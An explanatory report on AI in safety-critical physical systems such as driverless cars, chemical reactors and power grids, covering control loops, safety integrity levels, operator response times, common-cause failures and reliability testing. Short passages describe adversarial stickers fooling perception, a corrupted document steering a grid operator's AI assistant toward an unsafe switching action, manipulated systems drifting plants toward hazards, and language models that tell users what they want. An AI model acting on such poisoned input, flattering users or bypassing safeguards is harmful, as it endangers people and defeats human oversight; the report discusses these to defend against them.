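# AI in safety-critical physical systems: harm from the speed and scale of automated decisions

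## What these systems are and what AI changes in them

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a train's automatic brakes, a hospital ventilator and an oil refinery. Many of these systems are also safety-critical. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines a safety-critical system as any engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. The committee's examples include anti-lock brakes, traffic lights, gas pipelines and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors.

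Engineers have automated safety-critical physical systems for decades, and some are very safe. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, according to figures that the National Academies cite. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. In conventional systems, people specify in advance what the software should do, and other people check it against that specification. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a model fits a set of examples. A learned component is a part of the system that is trained this way. Its decisions can take effect before a person can judge them (speed), and one model can make a great many of them, in one plant or in thousands of vehicles (scale).

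### The control loop

A control system works in a loop of five steps. Sensors measure a physical process, and software uses the measurements to estimate the process's state. A controller decides what to do, an actuator such as a brake or a valve carries out the command, and the process responds. The sensors then measure the response, and the loop starts again.

A driverless car on a city street scans the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software estimates that a shape 40 metres ahead is a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, and predicts where she will be in two seconds. The planning software then selects a lower speed and the brakes engage, slowing the two-tonne car at a rate that depends on its tyres and the wet tarmac. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so if the software repeats this process ten times a second, it makes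 a new decision about every 1.4 metres.

A chemical reactor has the same loop at a slower pace. Suppose the reaction gives off heat and a jacket of cooling water carries it away. A sensor measures the temperature, the controller works out how fast it is rising and how far to open the cooling valve, a motor turns the valve, and more water flows. The temperature may take minutes to respond. Most reactions run faster when they are hotter, and past a certain temperature the reaction makes heat faster than the jacket can remove it. Chemical engineers call this a runaway, and the contents keep getting hotter even with the valve fully open.

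Software cannot injure anyone by itself. The chapter *Safety*, from a textbook for people who build products with machine learning, describes two ways software can lead to an accident. It can control an actuator directly, or it can give a person a result that they act on, as when medical software recommends an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and examining the model alone cannot establish it.

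### Harm, hazards and safeguards

Harm in this field means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and it helps to ask what energy or substance escaped and where it went. People get hurt when the energy reaches a body. A two-tonne car carries about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 50 km/h and four times as much at 100 km/h. The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* gives the example of a factory robot that handles a worker as an object to be moved, which also injures by motion. Energy that goes into the equipment damages property, as when a vessel splits under pressure or a turbine spins past its limit and breaks up. Environmental harm usually involves a substance, such as solvent in a river or gas from a pipeline. A reactor runaway can cause all three kinds of harm because the pressure that bursts the vessel also throws fragments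 at the crew and releases the contents.

Definitions of harm differ in marginal cases. Under IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants, damage to property or the environment counts only if it leads to harm to people's health (IEC, 2003). The National Academies count such damage as harm even when nobody's health is affected. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would also include psychological harm for AI systems, but they advise against adding harms to society at large, which they think current safety methods could not handle. A definition limited to physical harm is enough for cars and reactors.

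A hazard is a potential source of harm. In practice, engineers look for conditions of the system in which an accident is possible but not certain, such as a car travelling too fast to stop within the distance at which it can detect a pedestrian, or a reactor running hotter than its cooling can handle. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. The National Academies point out that the same aircraft can therefore face different standards in military and commercial use.

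When something goes wrong, the system should move to a safe state, one in which the hazard is under control. For the reactor, this might mean shutting the feed valves, opening the cooling fully and releasing the pressure. IEC notes that some processes have a safe state only while somebody or something keeps controlling them. The reactor is an example, because the chemicals already inside keep reacting after the feed stops and still need cooling. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

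Protection layers stand between the hazard and the harm. IEC defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation, and depicts a plant's layers as shells around the process. For the reactor, the innermost layer is the ordinary temperature controller. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm calls an operator. Next, a separate shutdown system with its own sensor cuts the feed. A relief valve opens under pressure even if every computer on the site has failed, a wall around the vessel catches spills, and beyond the wall there are evacuation plans. The arrangement depends on the layers being independent. If a sticky product can plug both the shutdown sensor and the relief valve, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the plant has fewer independent layers than the drawing shows.

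Layers also explain why a better component does not necessarily make a system safer. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve can be safer. The chapter applies this to machine learning, where more training may make a model's errors rarer, but each remaining error does as much damage as before unless something else in the system catches it.

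### Random and systematic failure

When a cooling valve seizes after years of corrosion, that is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict the day a particular valve will seize, but engineers can predict the rate across many valves, so a plant can plan for it with spares, tests and duplicate valves. A systematic failure comes from a definite cause in the design, the software or the procedures, and it recurs whenever that cause is present. If a programmer typed the wrong temperature limit into the shutdown logic, a replacement or backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way. Only a change to the design removes the fault. According to the IEC, engineers usually cannot estimate a statistical rate for systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

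The errors of a learned component are mostly systematic. The National Academies describe an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a model can have a low average error rate on its test pictures and still misclassify nearly every dog in the snow.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly, and engineers grade the reliability it requires in four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a protective function that sits idle until something calls on it, like the reactor's shutdown system, the grade sets the permitted chance that it fails when called. Other functions work continuously, and a dangerous failure of one of these leads to a hazard with nothing else going wrong. For them the grade sets a rate per hour:

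| Level | Dangerous failures per hour of operation | One failure on average every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The figures in years are calculated for one system running continuously. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. In process plants, the IEC wants designers to avoid relying on any single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because that performance is so hard to achieve and maintain for the life of the plant. It is better to change the process or add another layer of protection. An ordinary control system that does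 not conform to the standard cannot be credited with a rate better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is where the SIL 1 band begins.

Learned components are far less reliable than the upper SIL bands require. The National Academies compare the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image-recognition model with a common target of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is loose, because the 97 percent figure measures errors per picture on a general benchmark, while the SIL bands measure dangerous failures per hour. A car that misreads one frame also usually gets another a fraction of a second later. But no plausible conversion between the units would account for seven orders of magnitude, and several frames in a row may well contain the same error. The committee's remedy is to design the rest of the system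 to compensate, for instance with radar and lidar that still work when the cameras do not.

### Where AI sits in the loop

Control authority is what a component may do to the process without a person's approval. Giving a computer a lot of it is not new. Autonomous trains have run for years on London's Docklands Light Railway, an example in *The Safety of Autonomy*, a paper on how to assure systems that operate without human control. But the railway is a well-defined and fairly controlled environment. According to the National Academies, machine learning is attractive because it lets systems work in "open worlds", where they meet objects and conditions that no designer listed. AI can enter the loop at several points, and its authority varies considerably between them.

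In perception, a model turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings. Deep learning has had some of its clearest successes here, cutting the error rate on one image benchmark from 26 percent to under 3. A perception model has no formal control authority, since it only outputs a list of objects and positions, but the planning software in a driverless car acts on that list at once. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the car does not brake for them. Perception errors can also undermine the limits on where the car may drive. Engineers may approve it only for motorways in daylight and dry weather, but if it relies on a learned model to detect fog, it can drive on into fog that the model missed. People can also cause perception errors deliberately, for example with stickers that make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An accident that follows from such stickers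 should be classified separately from one that the model produced without interference, because an attacker is among its causes.

A learned model can also control the actuators directly, setting the steering angle or the valve opening. This gives the model the most authority, limited only by the hardware and by any runtime guard, a simpler mechanism that checks the model's commands and overrides unsafe ones. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the course, human champions beat it easily. The National Academies also warn that such learned controllers can become unstable and crash.

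A more cautious arrangement leaves the actuators to a conventional controller and lets the AI choose the target. In the reactor, a model might raise the target temperature from 80 to 84 degrees to get more product, while the old controller still operates the valve. The model decides where the process runs, within limits fixed by engineers. This is still considerable authority, because the plant can end up operating four degrees closer to a runaway while the valve controller works correctly and a person watching the valve sees nothing abnormal.

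An AI model that only advises operators has no formal control authority. It might predict that a pump will fail next month or recommend a lower feed rate, but a person decides what to do. How much protection that person adds depends on whether they have the time and information to disagree. Operators also rely on the absence of a warning, so a worn pump that the model doesn't flag keeps running.

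The newest arrangement is the language-model agent, a model trained on text that can issue commands to other software. Connected to a plant, it might read the logs, diagnose a rising temperature and change a setting. Agents have no standard level of authority. The permissions on an agent's account determine what it can do, which may range from only reading data to everything a human operator can do from the same screen. The National Academies see a use for language models in translating people's instructions into precise machine specifications. However, they judge that the models' performance falls short of safety standards, and they list false output, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, and vulnerability to manipulation as problems.

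### Speed and scale

Whether a decision is too fast depends on the person supervising it and the process it controls. A decision is too fast to supervise when it takes effect before anyone could judge it, as the car's braking decisions do. The reactor's valve moves in seconds, but the time to hazard (the time between a wrong action and the harm, if nobody intervenes) may be many minutes, long enough for an operator to do a lot. Ordinary automation is often faster than people too. Anti-lock brakes, for example, pulse faster than any foot could. Engineers accept this because they can write down the rule the brakes follow and test it before the car is sold.

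Scale has two forms. One model can make many decisions, as when a single program sets targets for dozens of controllers across a plant, or many machines can run copies of one model. If a model misjudges cyclists in low sun, every car running that version is a danger wherever the sun is low, while a human driver with the same weakness is a danger only on her own route. One corrected version repairs the whole fleet, but a faulty update spreads just as easily. Small failure rates also add up across many machines. If a thousand machines run around the clock and each has one dangerous failure per million hours, together they will have one about every six weeks.

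A bug in conventional software can also disable a whole fleet, because the software is copied to many machines. With a learned component, though, engineers know less beforehand about how it can fail. Every component in a traditional design has a written specification, whereas the National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. Engineers can't look through a few million pictures and find the error that will make the component misjudge a scene in low sun. They therefore have to approve it for fast decisions in many machines without a complete account of the conditions in which it fails.

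### What is in use in late 2026

Cars vary the most in how much control their automation has. A standard scale rates driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches; at Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request; at Level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within its operating domain. The National Academies, in a survey of practice through the end of 2024, placed most cars on the road between Levels 0 and 3. Level 4 driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

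In infrastructure the typical uses are more modest. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, and found AI "widely deployed" for tasks such as fault detection and predictive maintenance. Most of these uses are advice in the sense above. Because the review surveyed literature and did not count installations, it is a better guide to how AI is used than to how much. The National Academies describe a similar pattern in surgery, where models mostly identify organs, track instruments or recognise the phase of an operation, although researchers have also steered a needle automatically inside a living pig.

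The role of general-purpose models, including language-model agents, is the aspect of these systems most likely to change. Coldicutt and colleagues assume that these models will increasingly play some part in single-purpose systems. They expect the resulting risks to outgrow current assurance methods, partly because it is hard to get such a model to produce the same output twice.

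## Why speed matters: the time left for a person to act

A person who supervises a machine can prevent harm only if five things fit into the time to hazard. The person, or an alarm, has to detect the problem. The person then has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, and the process itself has to react. As a formula:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process lag < time to hazard

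Process lag is the time a physical system takes to respond after a person acts. Brakes need a moment to build pressure, and a reactor keeps heating for a while after the cooling valve opens. This delay uses up some of the available time even when the person has done everything right.

### A car at 65 mph

At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second. Suppose it is driving itself on a dry motorway while a person watches, and its software fails to recognise a stationary car 100 metres ahead. If nobody brakes, the two collide in 3.4 seconds. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 60 metres, so it has to begin within the first 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the person has 1.2 seconds to notice, understand, decide and press the pedal.

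Someone who is already driving might manage that. A supervisor must also recognise that the software has failed, which the obstacle alone does not show. If the car normally starts braking 80 metres from an obstacle, the failure becomes visible only when the car passes that point without slowing. By then the person has 20 metres left to act, which is 0.7 seconds. In experiments, drivers taking over from automation have taken longer than either figure.

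Steering errors leave even less time. If the software turns the car three degrees off course with 0.9 metres between the wheels and the lane marking, the car crosses the marking in about 0.6 seconds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 105 metres to stop, so an obstacle 100 metres away is already too close. Halving the speed on the dry road gives the person much more time to start braking, 5.8 seconds.

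### A reactor with minutes to spare

Chemical plants are usually slower. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. If a reactor's alarm sounds at 90 degrees, its cooling can no longer cope above 110, and the temperature is rising by one degree a minute, the operator has 20 minutes. A runaway reaction speeds up, so a straight-line estimate can be too long. Akintoye and Harrow check theirs against a simulation of the plant.

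Their formula measures time from the alarm. The time to hazard starts earlier, at the fault, and IEC 61511 defines it that way too. The difference matters because nobody responds to a fault before there is some sign of it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that if operators find a problem only on their rounds, which they make every four hours, the plant has to allow at least four hours for detection.

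In layer of protection analysis, process engineers estimate how often an upset will occur, then reduce that figure for each independent safeguard that could stop it. Counting an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard typically reduces the figure by a factor of ten, on the assumption that the response fails at most one time in ten. Bridges and colleagues, who work for a process-safety consultancy, apply this reduction only if the operator can respond within a maximum time. They normally set that maximum at half the process safety time or less, to leave a margin. The maximum must also be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, or more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The process safety time therefore normally has to be more than 10 minutes in the first case and more than 20 in the second.

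For the decision alone, they count 5 minutes for a clear alarm on a simple process and 10 minutes when the operator must diagnose the cause. The table applies these figures to the reactor, with assumed times for detection and action:

| Situation | Detection | Decision | Action | Total needed | Time allowed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm, valve operated from the control room | 1 min | 5 min | 2 min | 8 min | 10 min | Possible |
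| Same valve, but the cause needs diagnosis | 1 min | 10 min | 2 min | 13 min | 10 min | None |
| Clear alarm, valve turned by hand in the plant | 1 min | 5 min | 8 min | 14 min | 10 min | None |
| Clear alarm, set four degrees higher | 1 min | 5 min | 2 min | 8 min | 8 min | No margin |

The last row shows how an AI model can reduce the time an operator has to act, even without acting quickly itself. If the model raises the target temperature from 80 to 84 degrees, the site may raise the alarm setting by the same amount to prevent needless alarms. The window then shrinks from 20 minutes to 16, and half of that, 8 minutes, is only just enough time to act.

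EEMUA 191, an alarm-system guide from a British association of equipment users, is stricter. According to Akintoye and Harrow, it recommends giving operators at least about 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that is counted as a safety layer. They simulated three upsets on a distillation column at a petrochemical plant, including a compressor overheating from its 80-degree alarm to its 120-degree limit. They concluded that an alarm could not serve as an effective safety layer for any of the three, because each left far less time than the guide recommends.

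Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, prefers to assess operator response time case by case, and tells engineers to consider inexperienced operators and people who have never seen the alarm. In one of its worked examples, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and would overflow 7 minutes after the high-level alarm. The example allows 5 minutes from the alarm for the flow to stop. Bridges and colleagues would not count an operator's response as a safeguard with so little time.

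The guidance also varies on how much risk reduction an operator can be credited with. The fuel-storage group limits an ordinary alarm to a factor of ten and rules out SIL 2 or higher for any function that includes a person. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, accepts that an operator can be part of a safety function that reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, if the function meets IEC 61511. But HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets no minimum time for the operator to respond. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes some companies that gave alarms no credit and others that allowed a factor of 100.

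There is some evidence that trained operators can meet these targets. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, in which nobody failed. Operators took an average of 2 to 7 minutes, depending on the task, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. However, the supervisor started each drill by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it among many others. Operators are also more likely to respond correctly when they have more time. Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90 percent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes and a 99 percent chance within 40.

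They give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, however much time there is. This is a serious problem for learned components, since engineers cannot list all the ways one might fail. Operators do not need a diagnosis if the response is the same whatever the cause. For example, they can practise the instruction "Above 90 degrees, switch off the optimiser and open the cooling" and follow it whatever made the model go wrong. The alarm also has to be independent of the component that failed. If the same model controls the temperature and selects which alarms to show, one error can cause the upset and hide it.

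### Perrow's argument and the learned controller

These calculations treat one fault at a time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard theory of accidents in which several small failures combine. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the theory and applies it to AI.

Perrow argued that a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex will eventually have a serious accident even if its components are good, which is why he called such accidents normal. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling therefore shortens the time to hazard, and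 complexity lengthens the time operators need to diagnose the problem.

A fast learned controller can make a plant more tightly coupled. Suppose operators used to change the plant's temperature targets once a shift, and a model now changes them every minute. Units downstream may receive a new disturbance before they have settled from the last one, and operators no longer have hours in which they might notice a mistake. The controller can also add complexity. If it sets a reactor's cooling using readings from forty sensors around the site, a faulty flow meter in another unit can affect the reactor even though no pipe connects the two.

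Williams and Yampolskiy describe adaptive controllers from the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then became stable again, which engineers called bursting. During quiet operation, the measurements varied too little for the controller to estimate the process correctly, so its settings drifted until it lost stability. The oscillation then varied the measurements enough for the controller to correct itself. An operator who did not know about bursting would have found it baffling. The same thing might happen to a model that keeps updating itself in use, though not to one that stops learning before it is installed.

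There are good reasons to doubt that Perrow's conclusion always holds. Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades without a major accident, and researchers on high reliability attribute this to constant training, redundancy and staff who are free to act on local problems. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools, based on the point that an accident can be inevitable in theory but take longer to happen than the system's working life. AI could also loosen the coupling, for instance by holding a reactor steadier or by warning of a fault an hour earlier. Perrow's theory is most useful for finding where a new controller removes slack, and it does not predict how often accidents will happen.

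### The speed-oversight gap

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. They use the term "speed-oversight gap" to describe how AI systems can carry out decisions faster than people can monitor, check and approve them, which leaves periods when actions go unobserved or become irreversible. They also argue that faults may spread faster, because linked software can pass on a bad decision at machine speed, while physical failures in connected infrastructure can take hours to spread.

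The gap can exist even when a person has to approve every action. In one scenario from the review, an attacker corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and the operator, short of time and overloaded with alerts, accepts it. The scenario involves an attacker because the review is about security, but an accidental error in the document could have the same effect.

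Thapa and colleagues call the gap a qualitatively new challenge. Conventional automation already outpaces people, so the new element is giving that speed to systems whose errors are hard to predict. Only 23 of their sources dealt with failures spreading between systems, and the researchers acknowledge that direct observations are sparse. Their most practical suggestion is to assess a fault detector not only by its accuracy but also by the total time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including escalation and approval.

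### When speed protects people

Some automated systems prevent harm by acting faster than a person could, so waiting for a person is not always the safest design. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. A protective relay, which disconnects a short-circuited power line, has to act in a fraction of a second to prevent fire and damage. In the motorway example, if emergency braking starts half a second after the last moment at which the car could have stopped, the car hits the obstacle at about 32 mph. Asking the driver to approve the braking could easily add that much delay.

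*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes letting AI in infrastructure work without routine human involvement on tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, provided that the system's design and safeguards make it safe. The paper would require human approval before high-consequence actions, such as reconfiguring a network to restore service.

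A fast automated decision is dangerous when it could well be wrong, its effects are hard to reverse, and nothing equally fast checks it. An airbag is fast and irreversible, but like anti-lock brakes it follows a rule that engineers can test, and many designs fire only if a second sensor also detects the crash. A relay sometimes disconnects a healthy power line, which can be costly and can worsen an outage, but operators can usually reconnect it. A learned controller on a reactor may make mistakes that are much harder to foresee, but its speed matters far less if a separate shutdown system cuts the feed at a fixed temperature. Conventional software can also meet all three conditions, as the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX did.

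Emergency braking that relies on a learned model is a harder case. If the model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the car may brake hard in front of a lorry. The driver can override the braking, but perhaps not before the lorry hits the car. Designers have to weigh the collisions caused by false alarms against those that fast braking prevents. To do that, they need data on how often each occurs, as well as how much time the driver has to react.

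### Slowing the dangerous actions

Engineers can give people time to act by limiting how fast a controller may change something. Suppose the reactor's model wrongly sets the target to 100 degrees instead of 84. If the target can rise by only 2 degrees an hour, the change takes eight hours, and operators have a good chance of noticing. The same limit would be harmful if it slowed emergency cooling, so a sensible design lets the cooling valve open at full speed and restricts only how fast it closes. This is harder for a car, because neither braking nor swerving is always safe.

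A rate limit cannot stop slow drift. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes how a manipulated system could make many small changes, each plausible on its own, that together use up a plant's safety margin. A badly chosen objective could cause the same drift without an attacker. So the plant also needs fixed outer limits. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that AI should never be able to change shutdown settings or bypass the independent safeguards. This extends an old rule of process safety, that a controller should not be its own last layer of protection. An experimental guard around a learned controller applies similar logic and runs as fast as the controller.

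Staged authority means giving a system control in steps. A model might start by recommending temperature targets, later set them within a narrow band, and only then coordinate several units. Success at one stage is weaker evidence that the next will be safe than it seems. While the model only advises, operators can reject its bad suggestions, so the plant's safety record depends on their judgement as well as the quality of the suggestions. To assess the model separately, the site would need to record every rejected suggestion and work out what would have happened if operators had followed it.

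Operators also get out of practice as the AI takes over more of the work. By a formula that Bridges and colleagues developed, partly from judgement, an operator who handles a particular alarm once a year is about four and a half times as likely to get it wrong as one who handles it monthly. Drills count as practice in the formula, so a plant that gives AI more authority can make up for some of the loss with drills.

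In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in records of software agents that recent errors helped predict further ones, which is a reason to return control to a person after a run of mistakes. They tested their method for timing the handover only in simulation, and it assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. They note that if detection is slower, errors can build up before anyone takes over.

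Engineers can build in a delay before irreversible actions, such as adding a catalyst that can't be removed from the reactor. The system could hold the command for 15 minutes, show the operator what the command would do and why, and let the operator or a separate check cancel it. The delay has to be longer than a person needs to understand the command, and the plant has to be safe during the delay. A power grid can use both immediate and delayed actions on the same line. A relay disconnects a fault at once, but a person confirms that the line is clear of workers before anyone switches it back on.

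## Why scale matters: shared failures and the limits of testing

Engineers often fit two safety devices where one would do the job. A reactor might have two shutdown channels, each with its own sensor, computer and valve, so that either can cut the feed alone. Suppose each channel fails once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million times. If a single cause can disable both channels, that estimate is far too low.

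The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect one channel alone and those that disable every channel at once. Beta (β) is the fraction that disables every channel. If p is the chance that one channel fails when the reactor needs it, the chance that both fail is approximately:

((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The squared part is the chance that two separate failures coincide, and β × p is the chance of a shared one. With p at 1 in 1,000, the model gives these illustrative results:

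| Fraction of failures with a shared cause (β) | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when only a small fraction of failures have a shared cause, they make channels fail together much more often than coincidence does. If that fraction is 10 percent, adding a third channel of the same kind would leave the chance that all of them fail together at about 1 in 10,000, because the shared cause would disable the third one too. For hardware, engineers commonly assume a fraction between about 1 and 10 percent. They choose a higher value if the channels are the same model, sit in the same cabinet or are calibrated by the same technician.

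### Two copies of one network

The bottom row of the table applies when both channels run the same flawed neural network, the type of learned model behind most image recognition. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, right or wrong. A second copy therefore helps if one computer breaks, but not if the network misreads the picture. If each channel has its own camera, the two pictures differ slightly, and one copy may be right when the other is wrong. But a designer cannot count on this, because both cameras face the same low sun.

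An alternative is to have separate teams write different versions of the software and take a vote among their outputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the best-known test of this idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

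Versions of a program written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers make similar mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives another reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another version is more likely to fail on it too.

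Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and on the remaining 1 percent each version has a 10 percent chance of failing. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1 percent × 10 percent × 10 percent of inputs, which is 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent, and about what a beta factor of 10 percent would give. In general, if each version fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is p² plus the variance in difficulty across the inputs.

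Two networks trained on similar pictures probably have trouble with many of the same inputs, even if different companies built them. A camera and a radar are a better pair, because fog that blinds the camera affects the radar much less. If each sensor works well where the other works badly, the two can even fail together less often than independent devices would. Different versions of software are still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that they bring some gain in reliability over a single version. It is hard to know how large that gain is for a particular system.

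### A fleet on one software version

Common causes of failure affect a fleet of cars differently from a pair of shutdown channels, because the cars do not back each other up. A failure in one car can hurt someone whatever the others do. A shared flaw changes when failures happen, but not their average number.

Suppose each of 4,000 driverless cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of stopping dead in the road. The fleet averages four such failures a day. If the causes are separate, such as a loose cable in one car and a dirty sensor in another, a day with more than a dozen failures should happen only about once in ten years. But if every car has the same flaw, triggered by the same weather, all 4,000 stop together on one day in 1,000, on average. The average is still four failures a day, but a city that can easily tow away four cars could not cope with 4,000 at once.

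Real flaws fall between these extremes because the cars seldom all meet the same conditions at once. The driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars that might drive into closed construction zones. The US road-safety regulator believed that every one had the defect, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. But the defect could cause a failure only when a car came to such a zone. A storm or a power cut, however, can affect much of a city's fleet within minutes.

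### When the supervisors run out

Shared failures also overload the people who are supposed to step in. Some driverless cars can ask a person in a control room for help when the software is unsure what to do. The number of people busy at any moment is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose, for illustration, that 4,000 cars each ask for help every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes 2,000 requests an hour, which keep about 17 people busy. If a shared failure caused ten times as many requests, the control room would need about 170 people.

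The control room needs a few more than 17 people even on a normal day, because requests arrive unevenly. With 20 staff, about a third of the cars asking for help would have to wait, usually for less than ten seconds. If the cars asked for help independently, the hourly total would rarely differ from 2,000 by more than 100, and 20 people would be enough. A tenfold surge would practically never happen by chance and would require a common cause, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights.

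In such a surge, 20 people can still answer only 2,400 requests an hour. Suppose every car that isn't already waiting now asks for help once every 12 minutes on average, and stays where it is until someone answers. After ten minutes, about half the fleet would be stationary, and the last car in the queue would wait about 50 minutes. If the time to hazard is shorter than that, the human safeguard has failed, even with all 20 people working at full speed.

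Plants have the same problem when one model sets targets for many controllers. If a faulty reading leads the model to upset 60 of them at once, the operators may get 60 alarms. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes to decide how to respond to a clear alarm, so one operator would need five hours to decide on all 60. An assessment based on the operator handling each alarm separately would not include this delay.

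A control room can prepare for surges by having cars stop somewhere harmless without asking, or by giving one instruction to a whole group. Both options require fewer human decisions, but a wrong instruction has greater consequences because it becomes a common cause of failure across many cars.

### What a failure-free record proves

Scale also raises the reliability that each machine needs. Aviation authorities commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, one critical system has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. Showing that a system meets the requirement is much harder than justifying it.

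The obvious way to demonstrate a system's reliability is to run it for a long time and count failures. If it fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in t hours is e^(−rt), which falls to 5 percent when rt is about 3. So if a system has run for 3/r hours without failing, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below r, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of running that long without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

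For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, the upper limit of SIL 1, the rule requires 300,000 hours without failure. A hundred machines running continuously could accumulate those hours in about four months. For one failure in 100 million hours, the upper limit of SIL 4, the same machines would need about 340 years. If a failure occurs, the test has to be longer, because one failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and two raise it to about 6.3.

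*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

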